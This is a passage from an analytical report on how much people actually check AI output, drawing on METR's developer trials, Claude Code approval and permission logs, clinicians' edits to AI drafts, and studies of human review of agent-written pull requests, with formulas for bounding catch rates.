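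In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant found it plausible that early-2025 AI models slowed developers on the selected tasks, and worried mainly that people would draw broader conclusions from the result. The participant also said the trial had made them less confident in their current sense that AI speeds them up.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

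AI coding tools improved quickly, so METR began a second experiment in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

According to METR (2026), AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. METR writes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", where the negative number means less time, not a slowdown. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objects to claims that the new research showed an 18% productivity boost, because METR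 itself considered the data too compromised to be reliable.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

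Suppose developers have 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. If they submit every task, the trial would measure an average saving of 23%. If they hold back the 40 tasks where AI helps most, it would measure 5%, even with a fair coin flip, because the coin flip can only balance the tasks they submit.

Even after random assignment, some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Developers had also started running AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

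A study of checking could lose the same people. People who hand whole tasks to an AI agent may be the least willing to work without it and the least likely to read what it produces. If so, a trial that requires some work without AI would overestimate coverage. That's a guess, and the bias could go the other way if heavy users have learned from experience which outputs need checking.

### Later surveys and a different kind of trial

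Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The survey was designed to separate speed from value, because a person can save hours building a dashboard that they wouldn't have bothered to build by hand.

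METR is cautious about these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR thinks this is probably because they adjusted their estimates towards the truth, but says they might have overcorrected. It also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

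Most respondents gave fairly consistent answers to the different questions, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times, which METR notes is in line with what people reported at the time. The developers in the 2025 trial also thought they were faster then, so the two sets of self-reports could agree because people made the same mistake in both.

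The survey also asked how respondents review the work of their AI tools. Those answers might be the most useful part of the survey for studying checking, but METR hasn't analysed them yet.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, wrote that developers' preference for using AI had ruled out a randomised trial to measure its effect. Kwa also found that the ten developers in the original trial who had completed tasks under both conditions added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. This makes minutes a poor measure of checking, because a developer who reads twice as much code in the same time spends half as long on each line.

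METR has since tried a design in which everybody uses AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot that randomly gave participants one of two models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back a favourite task because METR chose the task. But the pilot compares only the two models, so it can't show how either compares with working unaided.

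### Designing a trial of checking

A study of checking can give everyone AI without any drawback, because people can only check AI output if they have some. The researcher can randomise whatever might affect checking, such as whether a draft shows the source beside each figure. Participants have much less reason to refuse, since both groups keep their tools. Randomising is only necessary for measuring an effect like this. Observing a random sample of people's outputs is enough to find out how much they check in ordinary work.

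Researchers should fix the list of tasks before assigning them, as METR did, and include every eligible task instead of letting participants choose which to submit. They should also fix the unit of work in advance, because a developer with AI might split one change into five small ones and check each briefly, which would count as five checks.

Recordings are most useful if they link each check to a particular output. METR's labels could show that a developer ran tests for four minutes, but a researcher studying checking also needs to know whether those tests exercised the AI's code. When several agents are running at once, it's probably better to record whether someone checked each output than to divide up the minutes. The researcher should ask participants about individual outputs and, at the end, have them estimate the share they checked overall. Comparing both answers with the recordings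 would show whether people report single checks more accurately than they estimate the total, as METR's developers did with time.

Recordings can also show when people break the rules. METR found AI use in three of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it wasn't allowed, though at least one case seemed accidental. It had already excluded another developer for widespread cheating.

Finally, the researcher should count the tasks that developers drop or leave unfinished. In the first trial, developers failed to complete seven tasks where AI was banned and six where it was allowed. These numbers are small and similar, and developers who completed everything still showed a slowdown of 21%. Developers in the trial also deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the task proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these to make sure the ban on AI wasn't the reason.

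When more data is missing, researchers can still calculate how much it could change the result. Suppose 100 outputs are eligible for a study, participants allow recording of 70, and the recordings show that they checked 42. Coverage is 60% among the recorded outputs. Across all 100, it is between 42%, if participants checked none of the other 30, and 72%, if they checked all of them. Researchers can't calculate this range for METR's second experiment because METR reported the share of developers who held back tasks but not how many tasks they held back.

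## Reading acceptance, edit and approval logs

AI products record a lot about what people do with their output, so an organisation can look for signs of checking without running a trial. GitHub counts how many suggestions its code assistant Copilot shows and how many programmers accept. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export the number of lines changed and every decision to allow or refuse an edit. Hospital systems log whether a clinician started a reply from an AI draft and how long the reply took, and companies that sell AI scribes can count how many words of a note the doctor changed.

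These records show what happened to an output, but a programmer who tests a suggestion before accepting it leaves the same log entry as one who accepts it unread. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* reasonably treats a high acceptance rate as a sign that suggestions are "relevant and trusted". But people also trust output that is wrong, and trust is a common reason for skipping a check.

### The most a team could have caught

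Suppose a team accepts 97% of the AI outputs it receives. If 3% of the outputs are wrong, the team may have checked everything and rejected exactly the wrong ones. If 10% are wrong, it caught at most 30% of the errors, since it rejected only 3% of the outputs. In both cases it may have caught no errors, because all the outputs it rejected could have been right.

Call the rejection rate *R*, the share of all outputs that people reject. Wrong outputs that people stop make up *q × k* of all outputs (the error rate times the catch rate). Each of these is one of the rejections, so *q × k* can't be larger than *R*. Dividing by *q* gives an upper limit:

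*k ≤ R / q*

In the rest of the rejections, someone needlessly turned down a correct output because they disliked the style, changed their mind or misread it. If these needless rejections make up a share *n* of all outputs, the catch rate is *(R − n) / q*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the team rejects 30. If 20 of those 30 were correct, the team caught 10 errors, and its catch rate is 10% rather than 30%. A log of clicks doesn't contain *n*, so it can only supply the upper limit, *R / q*.

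The same reasoning gives a minimum for escaped errors, *q − R*, which may be more useful to a manager.

| Error rate | Highest possible catch rate if people reject 3% | Highest possible catch rate if people reject 7% | Fewest escaped errors if people reject 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 0% of outputs |
| 5% | 60% | 100% | 2% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 7% |
| 20% | 15% | 35% | 17% |

*R* has to include every way of stopping an error. Programmers often accept a suggestion because it is nearly right and then fix it, which the log records as an acceptance. Leaving these fixes out of *R* could put the limit below the true catch rate. Counting every output that people rejected or changed before using it is safer, but it makes *R* larger and the limit weaker.

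### Approving what an agent does

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rejection rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Better models could explain the drop, but so could users tiring of the prompts or a change in which actions lead to a prompt.

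Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex, but it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens the argument. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people who reject 3% of commands could be stopping every dangerous one or none of them, and the formula gives no useful limit. Anthropic got better evidence by planting dangerous commands. Paid testers caught 13.6% of them.

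Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a higher rate than for commands. This is good evidence that people engage more with plans, but weaker evidence that they catch more errors in them, because a user may reject a sound plan when they want something else.

A command is also harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. However long users study that prompt, they can't spot a problem without opening the script. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

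Many actions never prompt the user for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. It also reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

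An approval rate leaves out actions the user was never asked to approve. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 go through under standing permissions, and the user approves 97 of the other 100, the approval rate is 97%. Yet the user had a chance to check only 10% of the actions before they happened. Claude Code's logs record whether each decision came from a setting, a standing permission or a one-off click, so analysts can separate the two groups.

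In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In those sessions, an automatic check now decides whether to allow most of the riskier actions, so a chart of approvals that runs through that month mixes decisions by people and software.

Automatic checks can also block harmless actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one blocked action, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". In March, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by its own employees' agents. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. False alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure, although the check has changed since March and probably stopped some real problems.

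People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, based on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve each step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem.

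That explanation is plausible, so a fall in rejections may partly reflect a change in how people supervise. But not every interruption means that someone caught an error. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to say they approved actions without close review.

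### Code that survives

Programmers can discard code after accepting it, so a stricter measure is how much of an agent's code remains when they commit their work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publicly log their work with coding agents. The researchers replayed each agent's edits in order, marked every line it had written, and looked for those lines in the commit.

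Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the lines survived. Users had left out most of the rest. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% survived. They say this higher figure may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny by users.

The security results weakly suggest that users checked vibe-coded work less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together. Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where the scanner flagged about three times as many flaws per line. This isn't conclusive, because people may vibe-code different kinds of software, and a scanner misses some flaws and raises false alarms about others.

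The 59.4% survival rate is based on everything the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced. Excluding those lines raises survival to 65.4% overall and 69.9% for vibe coding, so the study contains two figures of about 65% that mean different things. An upper limit on the catch rate should include the replaced lines, because agents typically rewrite their code after a user objects. That makes *R* 40.6%, and the formula gives a limit only if more than 40.6% of the lines are wrong.

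The data also leave out sessions in which the user abandoned all the output, which overstates survival. If those sessions produced a fifth as much code as the recorded ones, the true survival rate would be 49.5%. Code that a user moves to another file counts as deleted, which understates survival, but by a smaller amount. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form.

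Comparisons over time are even harder. The survival figure rose from 44.3% in the first data release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in September. Over the same period, the number of code projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The higher survival figure could come from better agents, less careful users or a different set of people.

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, about half in total. They pushed back about as often when vibe coding, so they weren't passive there either. Users also often stepped in before any code existed. Finishing a plan made up 0.1% of the agent's actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption.

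But pushback includes giving the agent new information or a new direction, and people can object to a program's behaviour without reading its code. User interface work had one of the two highest pushback rates, at 74%, perhaps because anyone can see faults such as a misplaced button. Users who object to every visible fault may still miss security flaws in the code they commit.

### Why clinicians edit drafts

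Clinicians can ignore an AI draft, use it as it is or edit it first. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) studied these choices in the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the data covered more than 55,000 patient messages, and clinicians chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of cases where they saw a draft. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% is a share of answered messages, clinicians used about four in every 100 drafts.

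An unused draft is weak evidence that someone caught an error. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones. When the health system improved its instructions to the AI, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. The drafts had probably just become more useful, but counting every unused draft as a caught error would make clinicians seem less vigilant.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to errors too. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates the amount without using edit logs. An AI judge compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete. The best models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. The researchers also treated one clinician's reply as another's draft, using 40 messages that three clinicians had each answered,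 and the reduction was 24%. By this measure, a colleague's reply needs about as much editing as the best models' drafts. Much of the editing must therefore come from differences in judgement and preference, unless the clinicians made mistakes in most of what they wrote.

Some edits to AI drafts matter a great deal. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested a reply about adjusting her diet, and a physician replaced it with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The AI's advice might have been accurate, so whether this edit caught an error depends on whether omissions count as errors. Other edits clearly aren't corrections. *Editing with AI* (2025) found that doctors often adapted generic answers to local practices, terminology and patients'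 expectations.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, edited 85.1% of 960 AI-drafted notes. In a separate sample of 356 notes, physicians had a concern about 32% of the drafts. Dividing 85.1 by 32 gives an upper limit on the catch rate of well over 100%, so the edit log alone is compatible with any catch rate. If the two samples were similar, at least 53% of all notes were edited even though physicians had no concern about them.

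The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave a perfect score to all 26 notes they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors found more problems but changed a median of only 8.3%. The samples are small, but the specialists were evidently rewriting notes for reasons other than the errors the survey asked about.

Someone has to read such edits to separate them from corrections. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 713 edits from 200 notes into overlapping groups. Tests and procedures were involved in 40.0% of the edits and medications in 27.3%, while only 3.1% changed the note's empathy or politeness. So most of these edits affected clinical content. But such edits include changing "cramping" to "cramping at night", which adds a detail without showing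 that the draft was wrong, and the researchers didn't verify whether the drafts or the edits were correct.

### Getting more out of the logs

Approval times can show that users approved some outputs without reading them in full. A team can estimate the minimum reading time by timing several colleagues as they read typical outputs as fast as they can follow them, then taking the fastest time. Suppose the minimum is 45 seconds for a 300-word summary, and users approved 400 of 1,000 such summaries in less time than that. Assuming they hadn't seen the text elsewhere, they read at most 60% of the summaries in full before approving them.

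Reading time should be measured from when the first words appear, because people often read while the AI is still writing. Someone who runs a good test has checked the output, even if they accept it quickly afterwards. Long reading times don't prove that someone read carefully. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study of 122 physicians, logged reading time rose when AI drafts were available. The physicians may have been examining the drafts closely, or they may just have had more text to read.

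The number of changed words is a bad measure of an edit's importance. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg alters one word, while a friendlier opening may alter 20. A reviewer should sort a random sample of edits by whether they corrected something false, added something missing, changed how certain a statement was, or only reworded it. Guo and colleagues classed edits like changing "due to" to "likely due to" as language and style, but a reviewer looking for errors should treat them as substantive because they change the claim. Two people should sort the edits separately, since even trained coders in that study reached only moderate agreement.

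If users edit 600 of 1,000 drafts, and a reviewer finds that users fixed a real error in 8 of 100 randomly chosen edited drafts, then users fixed errors in about 48 drafts overall. If an audit of the raw drafts shows that 100 were wrong, the catch rate is about 48%. Because the sample contains only eight corrections, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. Without the reviewer's check of which edits fixed errors, the edit log would be consistent with any rate from zero to 100%.

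Rates should also be split by risk. Out of 1,000 permission prompts, perhaps 20 are for actions that could do lasting damage, such as deleting a database. A user who rejects 30 prompts has an approval rate of 97% whether those rejections include 15 of the 20 damaging actions or none. An overall average would also hide the difference found in the February study that The Decoder describes, in which 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

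Finally, a team can test whether rejections rise when quality falls. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, to spot changes in vigilance. On its own, a fall in editing could mean better drafts or less careful doctors, so the team also needs to audit the error rate in each period. Let *f* be the chance that people reject an output that is right. The rejection rate is then

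*R = q × k + (1 − q) × f*

Suppose the error rate rises from 4% to 8% after a model update, and the rejection rate rises from 3% to 5%. If *k* and *f* stayed the same, *k* must be 51% and *f* must be 1%, so people rejected 51% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones. If the rejection rate had instead stayed at 3%, both *k* and *f* would be 3%, so people were no more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one. These estimates don't hold if the new errors are easier to see, or if users hear about the problem and start looking harder, so the best periods to compare are ones in which users didn't know that quality had changed.

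## Counting human reviews of AI-written code

Programmers who work together often review each other's code before using it, which leaves a fuller record of checking than a log of accepted suggestions. A programmer opens a pull request, which shows every line the proposed change would add or delete. Other people can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve the change. Someone then merges the change into the project's main code or closes the pull request. AI coding agents can now open pull requests too.

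On the website GitHub, anyone can read the review history of a public repository (the store of a project's code and its past changes), including who commented, when, and on which line. Researchers can therefore count reviews across thousands of projects without relying on anyone's memory.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined who had reviewed 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). They found no recorded review for 20,621 (61%). Only AI agents had reviewed another 7,625 (23%), and at least one person took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (16%). The paper misprints the share of reviewed pull requests with both human and AI reviewers as 40.34%, but its counts, 4,034 out of 12,975, make it 31%.

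The 16% could be too low, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues warn of this, but they counted changes with no human comment as unreviewed because the record doesn't show whether anyone checked them. The figure could also be too high, because they counted any human comment as a review, including "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Of the human comments on agent-written pull requests, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test.

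In the repositories where the dataset also included human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. By subtraction, the rate for agent-written pull requests in all the other repositories was about 10%. The low overall rate is therefore due more to where the agents were working than to how reviewers treat their code. However, in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes.

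Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In mid-2025, more than 50% of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written pull requests.

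How often people skipped review depended on the type of change. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of their refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip reviewing the agent changes that seem least risky. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because people rely on tests to catch later mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show whether the fix had worked.

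### Why the totals disagree

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question developers about their AI-assisted work. It also reports how often people reviewed code in 2,135 public repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. A merged pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. Between October 2025 and June 2026, people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower.

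That gap nearly disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues changed the weighting. They had first pooled all the pull requests, which gave more weight to projects with more changes. They then calculated a rate for each repository and weighted it by the number of core committers, the people who regularly add code to it. In June 2026, the pooled rates were 71.2% for AI changes and 78.8% for other changes, while the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%.

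An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen:

| | Large project | Small project | Pooled rate | Weighted by committers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core committers | 10 | 1 | | |
| AI changes reviewed | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% | 86% |
| Other changes reviewed | 810 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 86% | 86% |

Neither project treats AI changes differently. The pooled rates are 16 points apart because half of the AI changes come from the small project, where people review a smaller share of all changes. The pooled rate is the right one for estimating how much unreviewed AI code is entering these projects, but finding out whether reviewers are more lenient with AI code requires comparing changes within the same project.

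Estimates from Agarwal and colleagues' data vary even more. In the last month of data, 12% of agent-written pull requests, pooled across projects, had no human review. The average over the whole period, with every project weighted equally, is 34.5%. But in every month the median project merged almost none of its agent-written changes without review. A minority of projects skip many reviews, and each calculation weights those projects differently.

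A few accounts can also shift the overall review rate. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, whether or not they used AI. In June 2026, people reviewed only about 20% of the changes from these accounts. Their counts imply that people reviewed 68% of all merged changes, or 77% when these accounts are excluded.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count all pull requests, as Duma and colleagues did, or only merged ones. Suppose agents open 100 pull requests. People review 60 of them, reject 20 of those, and merge everything else. Coverage is 60% of all pull requests, but only 50% of the 80 that were merged. As with dismissed suggestions, researchers studying escaped errors need the second figure. But the rejected changes may include most of the errors that reviewers caught, so researchers can't calculate the catch rate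 from merged changes alone.

The choice of repositories also affects how much review a study finds. Duma and colleagues required 100 stars, Agarwal and colleagues required ten, and Bodkin and colleagues chose prominent AI projects. An obscure project may have only one developer, with nobody else to review the code. A company may require a second person to approve every change, which guarantees high recorded coverage but not careful reading. None of these studies covers private repositories.

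Finally, the rate of independent review depends on whether the developer who asked the agent to write the code is treated as its author or as a reviewer. On the average project in Agarwal and colleagues' data, someone other than this developer took part in reviewing 25% of merged agent-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 48%. If the agent is treated as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer and the 25% rises to 65.5%. Agent-written code then seems to get more independent review than human-written code.

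When measuring coverage, it makes sense to count developers' reviews of their own agents' code, since they can find errors in it. But these reviews should be reported separately, because a developer who misunderstood the task and gave the agent bad instructions may not notice that the code does the wrong thing.

### Detecting AI authorship

All these comparisons depend on knowing which changes AI wrote. Bodkin and colleagues looked for lines that coding tools add to the description of a change, accounts that belong to agents, and branch names (labels for a line of work) that begin with a tool's name. By the second quarter of 2026, they found such traces in 17% of pull requests.

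This figure is a minimum because some tools leave no trace by default, and developers can erase traces when they combine several small changes into one. Branch names, however, can lead to overcounting. When a branch name was the only initial clue, Bodkin and colleagues found further evidence of AI use for 98% of names beginning "copilot/" but only 42% of those beginning "claude/". The rest were uncertain because a person can choose the same name.

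AI-written changes that researchers fail to detect get counted as human-written, which makes any gap in review rates look smaller. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 changes, and people review 60% of the AI changes and 80% of the others. If researchers detect only 170 of the AI changes, the other 330 are counted as human-written, and the review rate for that group falls to 72%. The true gap of 20 points then looks like 12. The detected changes may also be unusual, because some projects ask contributors to disclose AI use and others give them reasons to hide it.

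Counting reviews from all non-bot accounts may overstate human review, because automated reviewers can post from ordinary user accounts. Duma and colleagues removed 588 comments on agent-written pull requests that had been wrongly attributed to people. They also removed 1,044 pull requests that were labelled as human-written in the dataset but had been created by automated agents.

### Whether a review examines the change

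A pull request can have a formal review without any comments on the code. After excluding the highest-volume accounts, Bodkin and colleagues found that only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests had a human comment on a particular line, far fewer than had a formal review. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that human comments on agent-written pull requests had a median length of 11 words, and that 24% had five words or fewer. A comment as short as "wrong sign here" can still identify a serious error.

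Bodkin and colleagues also counted comments per thousand lines in the pull requests that people reviewed. By June 2026, the rate for changes without signs of AI use had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. The rate for AI changes was 36% of the same baseline. They think this suggests reduced attention.

Much of the fall comes from pull requests getting longer. Their counts imply that the average reviewed change without signs of AI use grew from 366 lines to 603. Comments per pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, a drop of a quarter rather than a half, and AI changes received nearly the same number, about 1.11 each. Reviewers may well be paying less attention to each line, but the line counts include automatically generated files, which people rarely need to read line by line.

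*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Line comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of their own finding that coverage improved. Both could be true, because reviews can become more common while each becomes less thorough. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to approving agents' work, and they found no similar rise in approvals for human-written changes. However, they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments, so the two trends aren't independent evidence of carelessness.

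Finding out what reviewers examined requires reading their reviews. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) did this for 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary language how to behave in a project. About two thirds of these changes showed no sign of AI authorship, so the study is mainly evidence about how reviews work rather than about AI-written code.

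| What the reviews contained | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective review by anyone except the author | 721 | 25% |
| Review of other files, but not the instruction file | 949 | 33% |
| Comments on the instruction file, but nothing substantive | 408 | 14% |
| At least one substantive comment on the instruction file | 792 | 28% |

Only 28% of the pull requests had a substantive review of the instruction file, though a simple count would put coverage at 75%. The 28% includes reviews by AI. Yang and colleagues verified nearly 2,000 concerns that human reviewers had raised, but these came from just 468 pull requests, or 16%. The rate for all instruction-file changes is probably even lower, because the study excluded pull requests on which nobody but the author commented.

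Yang and colleagues called a comment substantive if it raised a genuine concern, such as a file mentioning a folder the project didn't have. Two people classified the comments without seeing who had written them. Their agreement on whether a comment was substantive had a Cohen's kappa of 0.918, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 19% of the human comments were bare approvals, while 40% of the AI comments summarised the change without judging it.

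Three AI agents with access to the whole repository then reviewed 446 of the pull requests. They raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. The scoring gave no credit for other valid problems, so it may understate how useful the agents were. But an AI review of an instruction file shouldn't count as a replacement for a human one.

Reading thousands of reviews by hand is slow. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to automate the related task of judging whether a pull request contains evidence that its changes have been verified. For instance, a change to how two components communicate should come with a test of the two working together. They compared 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from the same repositories. Their tool found more evidence of verification in the agents' work, though they had expected less. This fits with *Testing with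 Coding Agents* (2026), which found that, for changes of the same size, about 9 more in every 100 pull requests include tests when an agent is involved.

The tool failed the accuracy test that Dautovi and Wu set for it. It had to match human labels at least 80% of the time, but it matched them between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of evidence. The two people who supplied the labels agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.154). Running the tool again on the same pull requests changed a quarter of its judgements. Its judgements may also have favoured well-presented pull requests, since adjusting for size, included tests and links to a reported issue reduced the differences between agents and people by 34% to 60%.

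The two studies' kappas differ widely. Yang and colleagues' readers nearly always agreed on whether a comment raised a concern, but Dautovi and Wu's rarely agreed on whether the evidence matched the change. If two people can't apply a definition consistently, automating it won't make the resulting numbers reliable.

### A procedure for a private repository

An organisation can count reviews of its own code more accurately than an outside researcher can, because it has the logs from its coding tools and can ask its developers what they did.

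1. Export every pull request merged during a fixed period, with its changes, reviews, comments and timestamps. Count only reviews made before the merge. Keep the rejected pull requests in a separate list, because they may show errors that reviewers caught.
2. Sort the changes into those that AI wrote, those with no sign of AI use, and those that are unclear. Match them against the coding tools' logs, then ask developers about a random sample of the "no sign" group to estimate how many AI changes are missing.
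3. Sort the reviewers into the developer who instructed the agent, other people, AI reviewers and other automatic checks. Look at the busiest accounts by hand.
4. Draw a random sample of the AI-written changes that another person reviewed. Have two people read the reviews separately, with the reviewers' names hidden, and decide whether each contains a specific judgement about the AI-written part. "I ran this on an empty file and it worked" should count, even though it raises no concern.
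5. Take a random sample of the changes with no recorded review by another person. Ask whoever merged them whether anyone checked the code, and look for evidence such as a test log or meeting notes.

Suppose the organisation merged 1,000 AI-written changes, and someone other than the developer who instructed the agent reviewed 620 of them. In a random sample of 100 of those 620, 40 reviews are substantive, 45 are bare approvals and 15 contain only instructions to the agent or comments on other files. That suggests about 248 substantive reviews and 279 bare approvals. The organisation also examines 50 of the 380 changes with no such review and finds good evidence that another person checked five, which adds about 38 checked changes.

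The lower end of the range is 29% of the changes (248 plus 38). The upper end is 57%, which assumes that every bare approval followed a careful reading. The organisation should report both figures and state that it counted the remaining silent changes as unreviewed in both.

Sampling adds further uncertainty, because with 100 reviews the true share of substantive ones could be anywhere from about 31% to 50%, which moves the lower end by about six points either way. The uncertainty is greater if a few developers or projects produced most of the changes. In Dautovi and Wu's data, where one repository supplied a quarter of the agent-written pull requests, treating every judgement as independent made the intervals between 1.8 and 7.3 times too narrow. It's therefore sensible to calculate coverage for each developer as well as overall.

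As with edits to AI drafts, a fall in substantive comments from one year to the next could mean better code or less careful reviewers.

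## Designing a test with planted errors

Approvals and review comments show what people did with an AI output, but not whether it contained an error they should have caught. A test can avoid this problem by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Software engineers call this error seeding, and the idea is more than fifty years old.

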